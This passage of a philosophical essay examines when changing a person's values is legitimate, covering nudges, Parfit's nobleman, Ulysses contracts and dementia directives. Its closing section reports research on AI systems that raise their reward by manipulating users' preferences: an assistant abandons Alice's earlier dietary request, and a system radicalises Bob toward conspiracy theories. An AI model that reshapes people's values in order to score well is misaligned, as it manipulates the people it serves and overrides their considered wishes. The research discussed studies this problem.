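Later gladness is sometimes a mistake. Harman mentions a drug that would lead someone to make disastrous choices and feel happy about them. Deborah's gladness would not be like this. Harman also discusses a girl who has a baby at fourteen. As an adult, she admits that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, but she still prefers the world with her child in it. Harman thinks this preference is perfectly reasonable. But it is reasonable because she loves the child, and when she could still have waited, she had no child to love. So a preference can be reasonable later without being reasonable now, even if the person learns nothing in between.

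Harman still thinks that later gladness is usually good evidence. She would be glad to have worked on her paper, for example, because working was the better choice. But gladness is not good evidence when it comes from something else, such as love for a particular person or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. That inability is a problem for anyone who asks for new values. Harman imagines someone who doesn't mind being lazy and likes to challenge authority. Joining the Army Reserves would make them tough and respectful, and they would be pleased about it, but she denies that their later approval is a reason to enlist.

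How glad a person will be doesn't show whether a change was good. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely coping, and whose whole family would be considerably worse off if she had a fifth child. If she has the child, she will find the thought of a world without it unbearable. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad, as people are when they have been prudent.

Pettigrew thinks gladness involves the wrong comparison, because it shows which of two outcomes a later self prefers but not how good that self finds either of them. He gives the example of two pills that change a diner's tastes. One makes the diner love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and it comes with lemon sorbet. The other makes the diner hate lemon sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less, and it comes with chocolate ice cream. The first pill is obviously the better choice, even though a diner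 who takes it will wish for chocolate while enjoying the sorbet. A diner who takes the second will be glad not to have had the sorbet, but will have had a horrible dessert.

Pettigrew concludes that "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning is always mistaken as it stands, even about how to spend an evening. But Harman's more forgiving view seems right for choices like that. If a person's values stay the same, they rank the options in the same order before and after, so gladness is a reliable guide. It becomes unreliable when the choice changes the person's values, which is when a helper most needs a way to test whether the choice is good.

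### "As judged by themselves"

The best-known practical test of this kind comes from *Nudge* (2008), by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A nudge steers people towards an option without removing the others, for example by enrolling employees in a pension scheme they are free to leave. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

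Their critics sometimes read this phrase as an attempt to avoid the charge of paternalism. Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, accepts the charge and explains that the test limits what a paternalist may do. He compares a good nudge to a satnav, which may find a better route than the driver would but leaves the destination to the driver. In one of his examples, Luke has heart disease and forgets his pills, and he is grateful for the reminders his doctor sends.

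The test works less well when a nudge creates the preference it then satisfies. In another of Sunstein's examples, an automatic system enrols Mary in a cheap health plan with limited cover, which she likes and has no wish to switch from. If the system had instead enrolled her in an expensive plan with generous cover, she would have preferred that one. She would approve of either, so her approval doesn't help anyone choose between them. Sunstein suggests looking directly at which plan would make her life go better, or at what well-informed people choose when they have to make an active choice. He adds that the test would still rule out a nudge towards a plan she disliked. He also recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero finds that he loves Big Brother.

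Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that the test often gives no single answer for transformative choices, since people might be happy whichever way they chose. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, responds to an earlier draft of their argument with a case he calls Happy Parent. The government nudges a man into adopting a child, although he, like Pettigrew's adopter, would rather spend his time with his friends. He bonds so strongly with the child that he is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test. Yet the government steered him towards something he did not want, knowing that this would change what he wanted.

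Pettigrew points out that someone can be glad of a choice and still resent the person who steered them into it, because they want to be the author of their own life, mistakes included. It therefore helps a little for a helper to ask whether the person is glad of the help as well as the result.

### Asking before and after

The natural fix is to require approval both before and after the change. The nudge in Happy Parent would fail this test, and so would a nudge that led Deborah to conceive now. The test does less for people who ask to be changed. They normally approve beforehand, so it rules out only the changes they come to regret.

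It also has a counterexample, which Pettigrew adapts from Bykvist and calls Unhappy Parent. The man values his childless life highly and the idea of parenthood slightly more. If he adopts, he will come to think poorly of his life as a parent, but even more poorly of life without the child.

| Case | When he is asked | Utility of being a parent | Utility of staying childless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent | Before, or later if he doesn't adopt | 8 | 12 |
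| | After adopting | 128 | 4 |
| Unhappy Parent | Before, or later if he doesn't adopt | 128 | 120 |
| | After adopting | 12 | 8 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood at every point, so a nudge towards it passes the approval test. But the nudge leads him to a life he values at 12, when he could have had one he valued at 120 and only slightly regretted.

Pettigrew keeps the idea of asking at both times, but bases the answer on a weighted average of the values of all the man's selves rather than on his values at that moment. Suppose that before the decision the man gives his present self three times the weight of his later self. In Happy Parent, adopting scores (¾ × 8) + (¼ × 128) = 38, against 12 for staying childless. In Unhappy Parent, it scores (¾ × 128) + (¼ × 12) = 99, against 120. If he reverses the weights once he is a parent, adopting scores 98 against 12 in Happy Parent and 41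 against 120 in Unhappy Parent. The verdicts stay the same, so the nudge is legitimate in the first case and not in the second.

This deals well with Unhappy Parent, but it allows the nudge that made the original test look wrong. Pettigrew accepts that result. With his numbers, the nudge in Happy Parent fails only if the man gives his present self more than 29/30 of the weight, because the parent's 128 is so much larger than the other figures. Any intervention that produced enough enthusiasm could pass in the same way, including the imaginary treatment that makes a surgeon love sorting buttons.

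The protection has to come from the weights a person gives to their different selves. Pettigrew thinks, for instance, that a person need give no weight to a later self whose values are morally abhorrent. So the helper must find out what the weights are. Pettigrew suggests listening to what people say about their future selves and looking at their past choices. If someone has never set any weights, Pettigrew would require strong evidence of how they would set them, and he admits that this is hard to know. Finding out is easier for a friend than for a government, because a friend can ask. But the friend's opinion may well influence a person who works out the answer during the conversation.

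### When the deeper wish changes too

Perhaps a helper should ask about a person's desires about their own desires. This works well for Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants to be rid of his craving and would endorse its loss at any time. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) sets out a careful version of the idea and then raises problems for it. In this version, a person values something if she wants her desire for it to lead her to act and has no still higher desire that conflicts with this.

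An intervention can change a person's higher desires along with the lower ones. In a well-known example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, Ann is an exceptionally hard-working academic who came to value hard work by thinking about her life. Her colleague Beth is more relaxed, until the dean has brainwashers give her Ann's values overnight. Beth now wants to work all hours, wants to be moved by that desire, and feels no conflict about it. If only the present arrangement of her desires matters, she is as autonomous as Ann. Garnett's *Freedom and Indoctrination* discusses a general argument of this form, in which a manipulator ensures that the victim meets every standard condition for acting freely, including higher-order endorsement.

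*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) describes two responses from philosophers. Frankfurt and Michael Bratman look at how a person's desires fit together, while Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Mele also look at how the person came by them. The second approach gives a reason to treat Beth differently from Ann. It helps less if the helper only asks Beth to reflect on how she got her new values, since the brainwashers could have made her grateful to the dean.

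Pettigrew notices something similar in Happy Parent. Many liberals think people are autonomous if, on reflection, they endorse their ends and how they acquired them. The happy parent may well endorse both. Pettigrew therefore locates the wrong in the power of whoever did the nudging. He compares such a nudge to party propaganda in schools, which is wrong because governments should not shape their citizens' ends, even if the citizens end up content. On this view, a friend who talked the man into adopting would have done something much less serious.

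A helper could judge a change by the higher desires the person had before it, asking whether the result is what they hoped for. Beth's treatment fails this test and the addict's passes. But the test lets the earlier self decide, and Giang's later self might reasonably disagree with his earlier one.

### Asking a wiser version of the person

Both selves may be wrong because they are ignorant, tired or confused, so some philosophers ask what the person would want in better conditions. In an influential 1986 account, Peter Railton imagines Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A Lonnie who knew all the facts and reasoned perfectly would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids, and on Railton's view this is what makes the fluids good for him.

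Pettigrew reads Thaler and Sunstein's test as being of this type too, because it uses the judgement people would make with enough time, all the evidence, and no biases. Sunstein (2020) similarly holds in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that regulators should normally respect people's choices about their own lives if those choices are well informed and sufficiently free of bias.

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed a version for humanity as a whole. He wanted a very powerful AI system to act on people's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, as far as their wishes would then agree. He saw that the result might be too far from someone's present wishes for them to understand. His proposal also relies on the kind of people we wish we were,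 and those higher desires can change, so it has the same problem.

Idealising works for Lonnie because he lacks only facts, and his aim of feeling better stays fixed. When the values themselves are in question, the helper has to decide which self to idealise. With perfect information, the man in Happy Parent would still prefer his friends if the helper started from his present values, but his child if the helper started from his later ones.

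Someone could reply that an ideal adviser would have lived both lives and could compare them. David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised doubts about this in the 1990s. Some lives depend on not knowing about others, so a person who had lived many could not appreciate what it is like to have known only one. An adviser with that much experience might also be so unlike the real person that it is unclear why her opinion should have authority over him.

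Helpers also disagree about what counts as a flaw in reasoning. Pettigrew describes a worker who pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200. The extra £60 would do more good when he is old and poorer, but he cares so little about his retired self that he prefers to spend it now. If that is irrational, an ideally rational version of him would welcome a nudge to save more, but if it is merely his preference, that version would not. Pettigrew thinks the helper should nearly always use the person's own idea of rationality, except when they hold it only because someone misled them about the arguments. This limit seems sensible, since a helper who may correct both a person's facts and their way of reasoning can reach almost any verdict on their behalf.

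A person may have no settled inner self for idealising to uncover. Sunstein discusses this objection, which comes from the economist Robert Sugden and his colleagues, and gives the example of Gretchen, who likes the high-calorie meals in her canteen. When her employer puts the salads in front, she starts choosing salad and likes it just as much. She made no mistake in either choice, so correcting for errors would not reveal which she really prefers. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022) also argues against judging people's choices by those of an imaginary perfect reasoner inside them.

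### How the change came about

If no version of the person can judge the change neutrally, a helper might instead examine how it came about. Nora Ammann takes this approach in *The Value Change Problem*, a series of essays written with AI in mind. Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that some changes to them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change. A 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, makes the same argument. Legitimacy here concerns only how a change came about, not whether the new value is good.

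Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully and going to concerts until he hears what his friend hears. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation algorithm starts showing them one jazz video after another. Ammann looks at how far each person directed the process, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have done so at any time, but Elsa could not. Finley falls in between, since nobody forced them to watch but the platform may have encouraged compulsive viewing.

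Ammann offers this as a starting point, and it leaves some gaps. Most people acquire their first values as children, when they direct very little of the process, yet few of us think all upbringing is illegitimate. A person can also choose a terrible value freely and gradually, so a man who patiently trained himself out of pity would meet the standard.

A lack of options can shape values even when nobody is trying to. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour to illustrate what he called an adaptive preference. The fox's preference changes without his noticing, because the change relieves the frustration of wanting what he can't have. Elster distinguished this from the deliberate self-discipline of a Stoic, who knows what he is giving up. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when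 the option becomes available.

A woman who gave up her hopes of a career because her family would not allow one might ask for help to feel content at home. She chose to ask, she can stop at any time, and she will probably be glad afterwards. The change she wants would be deliberate in Elster's terms. But her wish for the change may have adapted to her lack of choices. A helper would do well to find out first whether she could have the career.

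This idea is easy to misuse against people whose lives one does not envy. Some writers have attributed deaf people's satisfaction with being deaf to sour grapes, and Harman notes that Elizabeth Barnes criticised this view in 2009. Harman believes that parents should cure a deaf baby if they can, which she knows is controversial, but she does not think deaf adults are at all misguided to be glad of their lives.

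### Reasons and pills

Suppose Daniel had instead asked for a pill that would make him love jazz by morning. He would have directed the change in the sense that he chose it, but he could not have stopped halfway or found out along the way whether jazz was worth loving. If jazz were not worth loving, weeks of attentive listening would probably have left him bored, but the pill would have worked equally well even for the sound of a dishwasher. So Daniel's love of jazz is some evidence that jazz is good if it came from the concerts, but not if it came from the pill.

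The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. People tend to grow fond of things just by encountering them often, so some of what Daniel gained at the concerts may have nothing to do with the merits of jazz. Persuasion can also go wrong. Harman imagines an explorer who will come home convinced by misleading evidence that her expedition was worthwhile. A persuader who picks only the facts that suit him misleads his listener in the same way, though she may feel that she reasoned her way to the conclusion.

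A pill also matters less when the person already has their reasons, as James does. A person who can stop taking a pill, as Tess did, keeps some of the control that Daniel would lose with a single irreversible dose.

### Where the tests agree

The table shows the results of the tests for two easy cases and two hard ones, assuming that the brainwashing is thorough and that Giang's pill would permanently give him the tastes he asked for.

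| Test | Treating an unwilling addict | Brainwashing | Nudging the happy parent | A permanent pill for Giang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later approval | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Approval before and after | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Weighted selves | Passes | Depends on the weights | Passes on Pettigrew's figures | Depends on the weights |
| Second-order desires after the change | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
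| Idealised self | Passes | Fails, if one idealises the earlier self | Depends which self one idealises | Depends which self one idealises |
| Process | Passes | Fails | Doubtful | Doubtful, as he can't stop halfway |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, addiction and brainwashing are the standard examples of threats to self-government, although philosophers find it very hard to say how they differ from ordinary influences. Treating the unwilling addict passes every test, but brainwashing clearly fails only the tests that use something besides the person's judgment afterward. A helper therefore can't rely on later approval alone to show that a change was good, or on second-order approval that the change could have produced.

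The remaining tests give different results for the happy parent because they weigh his earlier wishes differently against a love he could feel only later. More facts about him would not settle how much those wishes should count. Giang's case is easier in practice because he has another way to get what he wants. If the evenings with Gail would give him the same tastes as the pill, they do at least as well on every test in the table, and he could stop after any evening.

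## Consent and binding instructions when values will change

Giang can stop after any evening with Gail, but each time he decides, he is slightly more frivolous than when he began. He could guard against going too far by asking Gail, before they start, to stop seeing him if he ever gives up serious books. If he later tells her to forget the request, she has to decide whether he is entitled to cancel it.

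### The nobleman and his wife

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, gave the best-known example of this problem. A young Russian in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He regards his ideals as essential to him, and wants her to think that he no longer exists if he loses them. In middle age he does change his mind, and tells her he releases her from the promise.

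Most people think that whoever receives a promise can cancel it, provided they are of sound mind, so the nobleman's release would normally free his wife. Someone who has promised never to give a friend cigarettes may ignore the friend's begging, but Parfit says this is because addiction clouds the friend's judgement. Extraordinary temptation does the same, as with Odysseus, whose crew tied him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Nothing clouds the nobleman's judgement, so if the promise still binds his wife, Parfit argues, it must be because the man releasing her is in some sense not the man she made it to.

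To explain that sense, Parfit compares people with nations. After the Norman Conquest, it may be unclear whether the same nation survived in England. But once we know how far the people and their political system continued, there is nothing more to know. Parfit thinks a person's survival likewise consists in links of memory, intention and character, which can be stronger or weaker. Where they are weak, it makes sense to speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife may then feel that she owes her promise to the young man she married, much as she might owe a dead man a promise to help his children. Parfit claims only that his view of persons makes her attitude more plausible.

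Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, thinks Parfit overlooks an implication of his own view. Parfit holds that people can make promises only on their own behalf and can't bind their later selves. But the young man is giving away land that only his later self will own. If the two selves are separate parties, it is hard to see what right the young man had to do this. If they aren't, the older man can release his wife from her promise.

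Beck adds that the wife will have changed too. If about twenty years is long enough to make the husband a new person, it may also have made her a new person, who never promised anything. Her marriage vows would have lapsed as well, which would make her the young man's widow and leave nobody able to revoke the document. More realistically, the older man still has many of the young man's memories, traits and projects, so he would keep some right to release her, and she would keep some of her obligation.

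Other critics draw on Kant to argue that even people who accept Parfit's theory have practical grounds for setting it aside when they decide what to do, according to *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* (Anomaly 2008). Christine Korsgaard, for example, argued that someone with one body and one life has to act as a single agent. Anomaly thinks these replies fail. But if they succeed, the nobleman is one man who has changed his plans, which people are allowed to do.

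Sympathy for the wife's refusal may also depend on the young man's cause. Suppose he had despised the peasants and made her promise never to let him give them anything, then came to pity them in middle age. Few people would want her to hold him to that promise, although it has the same form. Burri's example of Fernanda raises a similar doubt about giving priority to present values when later ones are morally better.

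Pettigrew treats the nobleman's case as related to Fernando's. Pettigrew's weighted average could help the young man decide whether to sign the document, but it doesn't settle what the wife's promise requires of her twenty years later. The promise gives her a good reason to resist a passing mood of her husband's, but a weaker reason to resist his considered change of mind, unless other people would suffer from the change.

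### Gandhi and the small pills

The nobleman feared losing his ideals against his will. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (Scott Alexander, 2012) retells a thought experiment from the online forum LessWrong in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, even for $1 million, because he doesn't want people to die and knows that they would if he took it.

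Gandhi would presumably be content as a murderer, but he chooses by the values he has now, and by those values that would be a terrible result. The same reasoning applies to most goals. A person who cares about something can usually expect to do less for it if they stop caring, so they have a reason to avoid changes that would make them stop.

People often accept such changes anyway. Some, like James, already think the motive they would lose is bad. Others expect to learn something, as Effie did when she considered the army. Many don't notice they are making a choice about their values, because the change comes with a job, a marriage or a group of friends.

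Another reason is that values can change in small steps. Alexander imagines a weaker pill that reduces Gandhi's reluctance to murder by only 1%, again for $1 million. Gandhi could give the money to charity and would still be one of the most peaceful people alive, so he accepts. He might be willing to take five of these pills and then stop at 95% of his original reluctance. But the 95% Gandhi, who minds violence a little less, decides about the sixth pill, and he would be comfortable at 90%. The 90% Gandhi would be comfortable at 85%. If each pill removes one percentage point of the original reluctance, then after 100 pills Gandhi has $100 million and no reluctance left. Each choice was reasonable by the values he held when he made it, but the original Gandhi would have been horrified by the result.

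Refusing the first pill would avoid this, but Gandhi would then be turning down a lot of money for charity to prevent a change that hardly anyone would notice. Alexander suggests that Gandhi instead commit in advance to a limit. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls this limit a "Schelling fence", after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on an arbitrary point because it stands out.

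The 95% Gandhi would like to set his own fence at 90%. The original fence holds only because Gandhi set it before he changed, so his friend is in the same position as the nobleman's wife. The friend should clearly follow the original instructions, since people would die if he didn't. Gail could enforce Giang's limit much less strictly, because nobody is harmed if he becomes sillier than he planned.

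Alexander also describes playing a computer game until sunrise, ten minutes at a time, after meaning to stop at midnight. The player will regret this in the morning and can be stricter the next night, but Gandhi will have no regrets after his last pill because his values will have changed. So when someone's values are changing slowly, a helper could write down at the start how far the person wanted to go, and compare later stages with that record instead of with the previous month.

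### A choice made with the stimulator off

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutchman with advanced Parkinson's disease. Electrodes in his brain had eased his symptoms for three years, but the stimulation had also made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and could no longer make competent decisions. A mood-stabilising drug didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the current, his judgement returned, but his movement became so bad that he was bedridden. They found no setting that avoided both problems, so he had to choose between being manic and being bedridden.

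The patient could live in a nursing home without stimulation, clear-minded but severely disabled, or in a psychiatric hospital with stimulation, manic but able to move and look after himself fairly well. His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, because they considered him competent to decide only then. He chose stimulation, and they had him legally committed to a psychiatric ward, as he wished.

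Asking him while he was manic would not have tested his consent, because the mania prevented him from weighing the options. But the timing may have influenced his answer, since he decided while he was bedridden and could only remember the mania. He had lived in both conditions, however, so he knew much more about his options than the person considering Dracula's offer. With the stimulator on, he couldn't competently withdraw his consent, but his doctors could turn it off for a few hours to restore that ability and ask him again.

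In *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, Meier and D'Sa (2025) argue that doctors should more often assess patients both with stimulation on and with it off. English law presumes that people over 16 can make their own medical decisions. If there is doubt, doctors must find out whether the patient can understand the relevant information, remember it, weigh it and communicate a decision. Stimulation can cause a patient to gain or lose the capacity to decide. It can also change what a competent patient chooses.

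Meier and D'Sa illustrate this with a fictional patient, Ruth, who has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. She can have a simple operation that leaves the cancer in place or a harder one that might remove it. When her stimulator is on, her mood is low and the harder operation seems unbearable, but when it is off, she feels confident enough to have that operation. She passes the legal test both times. Meier and D'Sa consider five ways to proceed.

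| What the doctors could do | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the choice she makes in her usual state | She will probably live with the result in that state | Her settings may have to change later |
| Follow her latest choice | She has had the most time to think | She may have made it in a state she has hardly lived in |
| Follow her earliest choice | She probably made it in her usual state | She had the least time to think, and the law would have to change |
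| Show her the reasons she gave in the other state | It gives the fullest picture of what she wants | It is slow, and she always has to judge from one state or the other |
| Alter the treatments until she makes the same choice in both states | It removes the conflict | It is often impossible, and may leave her little to choose from |

They don't choose between these. Ruth has no neutral state from which to compare her two sets of reasons, and a doctor would seldom know her well enough to tell which choice best fits her life story. The law generally follows a competent patient's latest decision, so it avoids the question of which Ruth is more authentic. Meier and D'Sa add that doctors can offer to change the setting but can't insist on it.

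### Asking in advance for compulsory treatment

Some people with bipolar disorder want the decisions they make while well to override those they make during a manic episode, when they may spend their savings and refuse all treatment. Doctors usually can't intervene until there is a risk of serious harm to health, but as Matthé Scholten of Ruhr University Bochum (2023) explains, the social and financial damage often comes sooner. A self-binding directive, or "Ulysses contract", lets a person who is well request compulsory treatment for a future episode, even if they refuse it then.

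The Netherlands is one of very few countries where such a directive has legal force. The original statute, published in the official gazette, the Staatsblad (2006), took effect in 2008. The patient and a psychiatrist wrote the directive together and described the circumstances that should trigger it. If those circumstances arose, doctors could admit the patient before the patient became dangerous, but they needed a judge's authorisation if the patient objected. A new law on compulsory care replaced these rules in 2020. According to *Wat is een zelfbindingsverklaring?* (2020), a guide from the Dutch care provider Fivoor, patients also state which kinds of compulsory care they accept, for how long, and whom the staff may contact.

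Few people use the scheme. The Dutch Ministry of Health's *Ketenmonitor Wvggz 2023* (2024) counted 15,655 court authorisations for compulsory care in 2023. Only about three a month, or roughly one in 400, were based on a self-binding directive. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven patients who had a directive, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. They mostly valued the directives, for the early treatment and for the conversations involved in writing one. One patient said they never became dangerous enough for ordinary compulsory admission. But many professionals knew little about the directives, the court procedure was long and complicated, and patients were disappointed when staff didn't follow what they had written.

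Self-binding appeals to many patients who have never had the chance to use it. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 932 people in the UK who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77% of whom thought self-binding was a good idea. Support among patients generally may be lower, because the response rate was below 6% and respondents were first told that some people thought it a good idea. Among the supporters who gave clear reasons, 89% said that their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. One wrote: "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." Of the 65 opponents who explained their view, 26 said that their thinking when ill was still valid.

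Their objection is strongest when the directive works as intended and treatment starts early, while the person may still be able to make a competent decision. Overruling them then is much like the wife's refusal to listen to her husband, and the excuse that applies to Odysseus doesn't apply. It is still easier to justify than in the nobleman's story, because people with repeated episodes know from experience what they are trying to prevent, and they usually recover and can then rewrite the directive. The Dutch patient with the stimulator, by contrast, had asked to stay in a state where he could not reconsider.

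### The Dworkin–Dresser dispute

Someone with advanced dementia will not recover to say whether a directive they signed earlier was a good idea. In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She no longer remembered names and seemed to open her mystery novel at a random page each day, yet he thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo, while competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she developed after dementia set in.

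Dworkin thought doctors should obey Margo's earlier instruction. He distinguished people's "experiential interests" in enjoying what they do from their "critical interests" in living the kind of life they believe is good. Margo enjoys her days, but she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so her earlier view stands. He argued that respecting a person's autonomy includes respecting what they decided when they were able to decide. He accepted that doctors would find it hard to let a cheerful woman die.

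The law professor Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that Margo's present interests should come first. People sign such documents with little idea of what dementia will be like, and can't correct them later if it turns out to be better than they feared. Lyreskog and McKeown note that philosophers have since applied Paul's work on transformative experience to these directives. Dresser also pointed out that, on Parfit's theory, Margo may have so little in common with the woman who signed that the signature has no authority over her.

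Parfit's theory thus supports the earlier self in the nobleman's case and undermines it in Margo's. The nobleman's wife has to decide who can release her from a promise, while Margo's doctors have to decide who may refuse treatment for the patient in front of them. Dresser seems right that a directive should count for less when following it would mean the death of a contented person. Dworkin's argument is more persuasive when the patient is miserable, or when honouring her old convictions would not harm her in any way she would notice, such as keeping to a religious diet she once cared about.

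Agnieszka Jaworska suggested in 1999 that both sides had underestimated some patients. A person who can't plan or remember much may still believe that some things are important, not just pleasant. Carers should then take those values seriously, even if they differ from the person's earlier ones.

English law leaves some room for a patient's later behavior to override an advance refusal of treatment. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, patients need capacity to formally withdraw a refusal. But the refusal also lapses if they have done anything clearly inconsistent with it, and the Act doesn't specify that they must have had capacity at the time.

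In 2016 a Dutch doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with severe dementia who had asked for euthanasia in writing but had since given mixed signals about whether she wanted to die. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee, and relatives held her when she moved during the injection. A court acquitted the doctor in 2019, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that doctors may act on such a written request under strict conditions.

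### Consent to psychedelic therapy

A patient who takes psilocybin can't withdraw consent for the hours the drug lasts, and nobody can stop its effects. The patient also agrees to an experience that may alter how they judge it afterwards. The evidence for lasting changes in values is thin, but a patient might reasonably want to be told of the possibility.

The bioethicists William Smith and Dominic Sisti therefore argued in *Ethics and ego dissolution* (2021) for a fuller consent process than psychiatric drugs usually involve. They advised clinicians to discuss possible changes in personality and worldview as well as the ordinary risks. In 2024 Mason Marks and colleagues recommended that clinicians disclose potential changes in personality and in beliefs about the basic nature of reality. They also recommended disclosing the risk of lasting disturbances of perception, the limited role of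 physical touch, and the danger of abuse or coercion by a therapist.

Psychedelics make people suggestible, so a patient who is told that the drug may make them more spiritual could become more spiritual partly because they were told. Saying nothing would be worse, since a committed atheist or a devout believer might refuse the treatment if they knew about this possible effect. A clinician can limit the problem by saying that some people report such changes, others don't, and nobody can predict which way a particular patient's beliefs will move. Patients could also write down before treatment what they would be sorry to stop caring about.

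Some US states now regulate these sessions. In Oregon, licensed centres have offered psilocybin to adults aged 21 and over since 2023, with no diagnosis needed. State rules require a preparation session and a signed consent form, which explains that the service isn't medical treatment and that the drug's risks and benefits are not fully understood. Facilitators, who supervise the sessions, must get written consent to any supportive touch before the client takes the drug. They must also work "nondirectively", without giving direct advice or interpreting what the client says. This makes a suggestible client less likely to adopt the facilitator's values.

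Colorado's centres began offering sessions in 2025. The state's law provides for a preparation session and a follow-up session, and participants must sign a form confirming that they have received health information and know about the risk factors. New Mexico passed a law in 2025 for a medical programme in which clinicians will treat patients with particular conditions. The state has until the end of 2027 to start the programme.

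A signed consent form covers the next session. By the time a client consents to another, their values may already have changed, as Gandhi's have by his sixth pill in the thought experiment. A facilitator could ask whether the client still wants what they described before the first session and, if not, whether they can explain why.

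## What goes wrong when an AI system is scored by preferences it can change

Giang's instruction left Gail to decide whether he could cancel it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem with an AI assistant in Gail's place. Alice has health problems, so she asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food.

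So far Alice is much like Parfit's nobleman. But suppose the developers trained the assistant to make Alice as satisfied as possible in the future, and during training, soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. The assistant will then score best if it ignores her first request and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

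Gail has no stake in which values Giang ends up with. Developers, however, often train an AI system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the system until it scores well. If the score depends on a person's satisfaction, the system can raise it by giving them what they want, or by changing what they want to something easier to provide. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned of this in 2019, and later co-wrote the 2024 paper that is the starting point for formal work on which of a person's changing preferences the score should use.

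### A reward that depends on the person's outlook

Researchers usually describe such a system with a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action and the world moves from one state to another. A reward function, which stays the same throughout, gives each step a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

Carroll and colleagues' "dynamic-reward" version has five parts:

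- The states describe the world outside the person, such as what is in Alice's fridge.
- The outlooks, which the paper calls cognitive states, include anything in the person that affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- The actions are what the system can do, including nothing.
- The transition rule gives the probability of each next state and next outlook, given the present ones and the system's action.
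- Each outlook has its own reward function, which scores every possible step.

An action can change a person's outlook, and the person may score the same step differently under the new outlook. They can also use one outlook to score steps that happen while they have another. For example, a sober man can say what he thinks of a barman serving him when he is drunk.

An outlook is broader than a person's values. Current methods for inferring from people's choices what they want can't reliably separate lasting values from hunger, bias or mistaken beliefs, so the model doesn't specify what should count as a real change of preference.

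### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist from the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to his ordinary outlook. His two outlooks score the system's actions like this:

| Bob's outlook | System leaves him alone | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
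| Ordinary | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob's outlook at each step determines the system's score for that step. Leaving him alone for *n* steps scores 10*n*. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step scores −100 at the first step, when he still has his ordinary outlook, and 100 at each later step, for a total of 100(*n* − 1) − 100.

Over one step, leaving him alone scores 10 and showing him the theories scores −100. Over two steps, the scores are 20 and 0. Over three, they are 30 and 100, and each extra step adds 90 to the lead of showing him the theories. So when the horizon, the number of steps that count, is longer than two, the highest-scoring policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

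The result depends on which outlook does the scoring. These are the totals for three steps:

| Policy | Outlook he has at each step | Ordinary outlook throughout | Conspiracy outlook throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 30 | 30 | −300 |
| Show him conspiracy theories | 100 | −300 | 300 |

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every outlook the person could reach. Bob's situation is ambiguous because the best policy is to always leave him alone according to one outlook, and to never leave him alone according to the other. Using Pettigrew's weighted average of these numbers, the system would leave Bob alone only if his ordinary outlook had more than about 65% of the weight.

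They also define an influence incentive. An objective creates one if every best policy under it makes a person's outlook develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. The change counts even if it is only an unintended side effect of scoring well.

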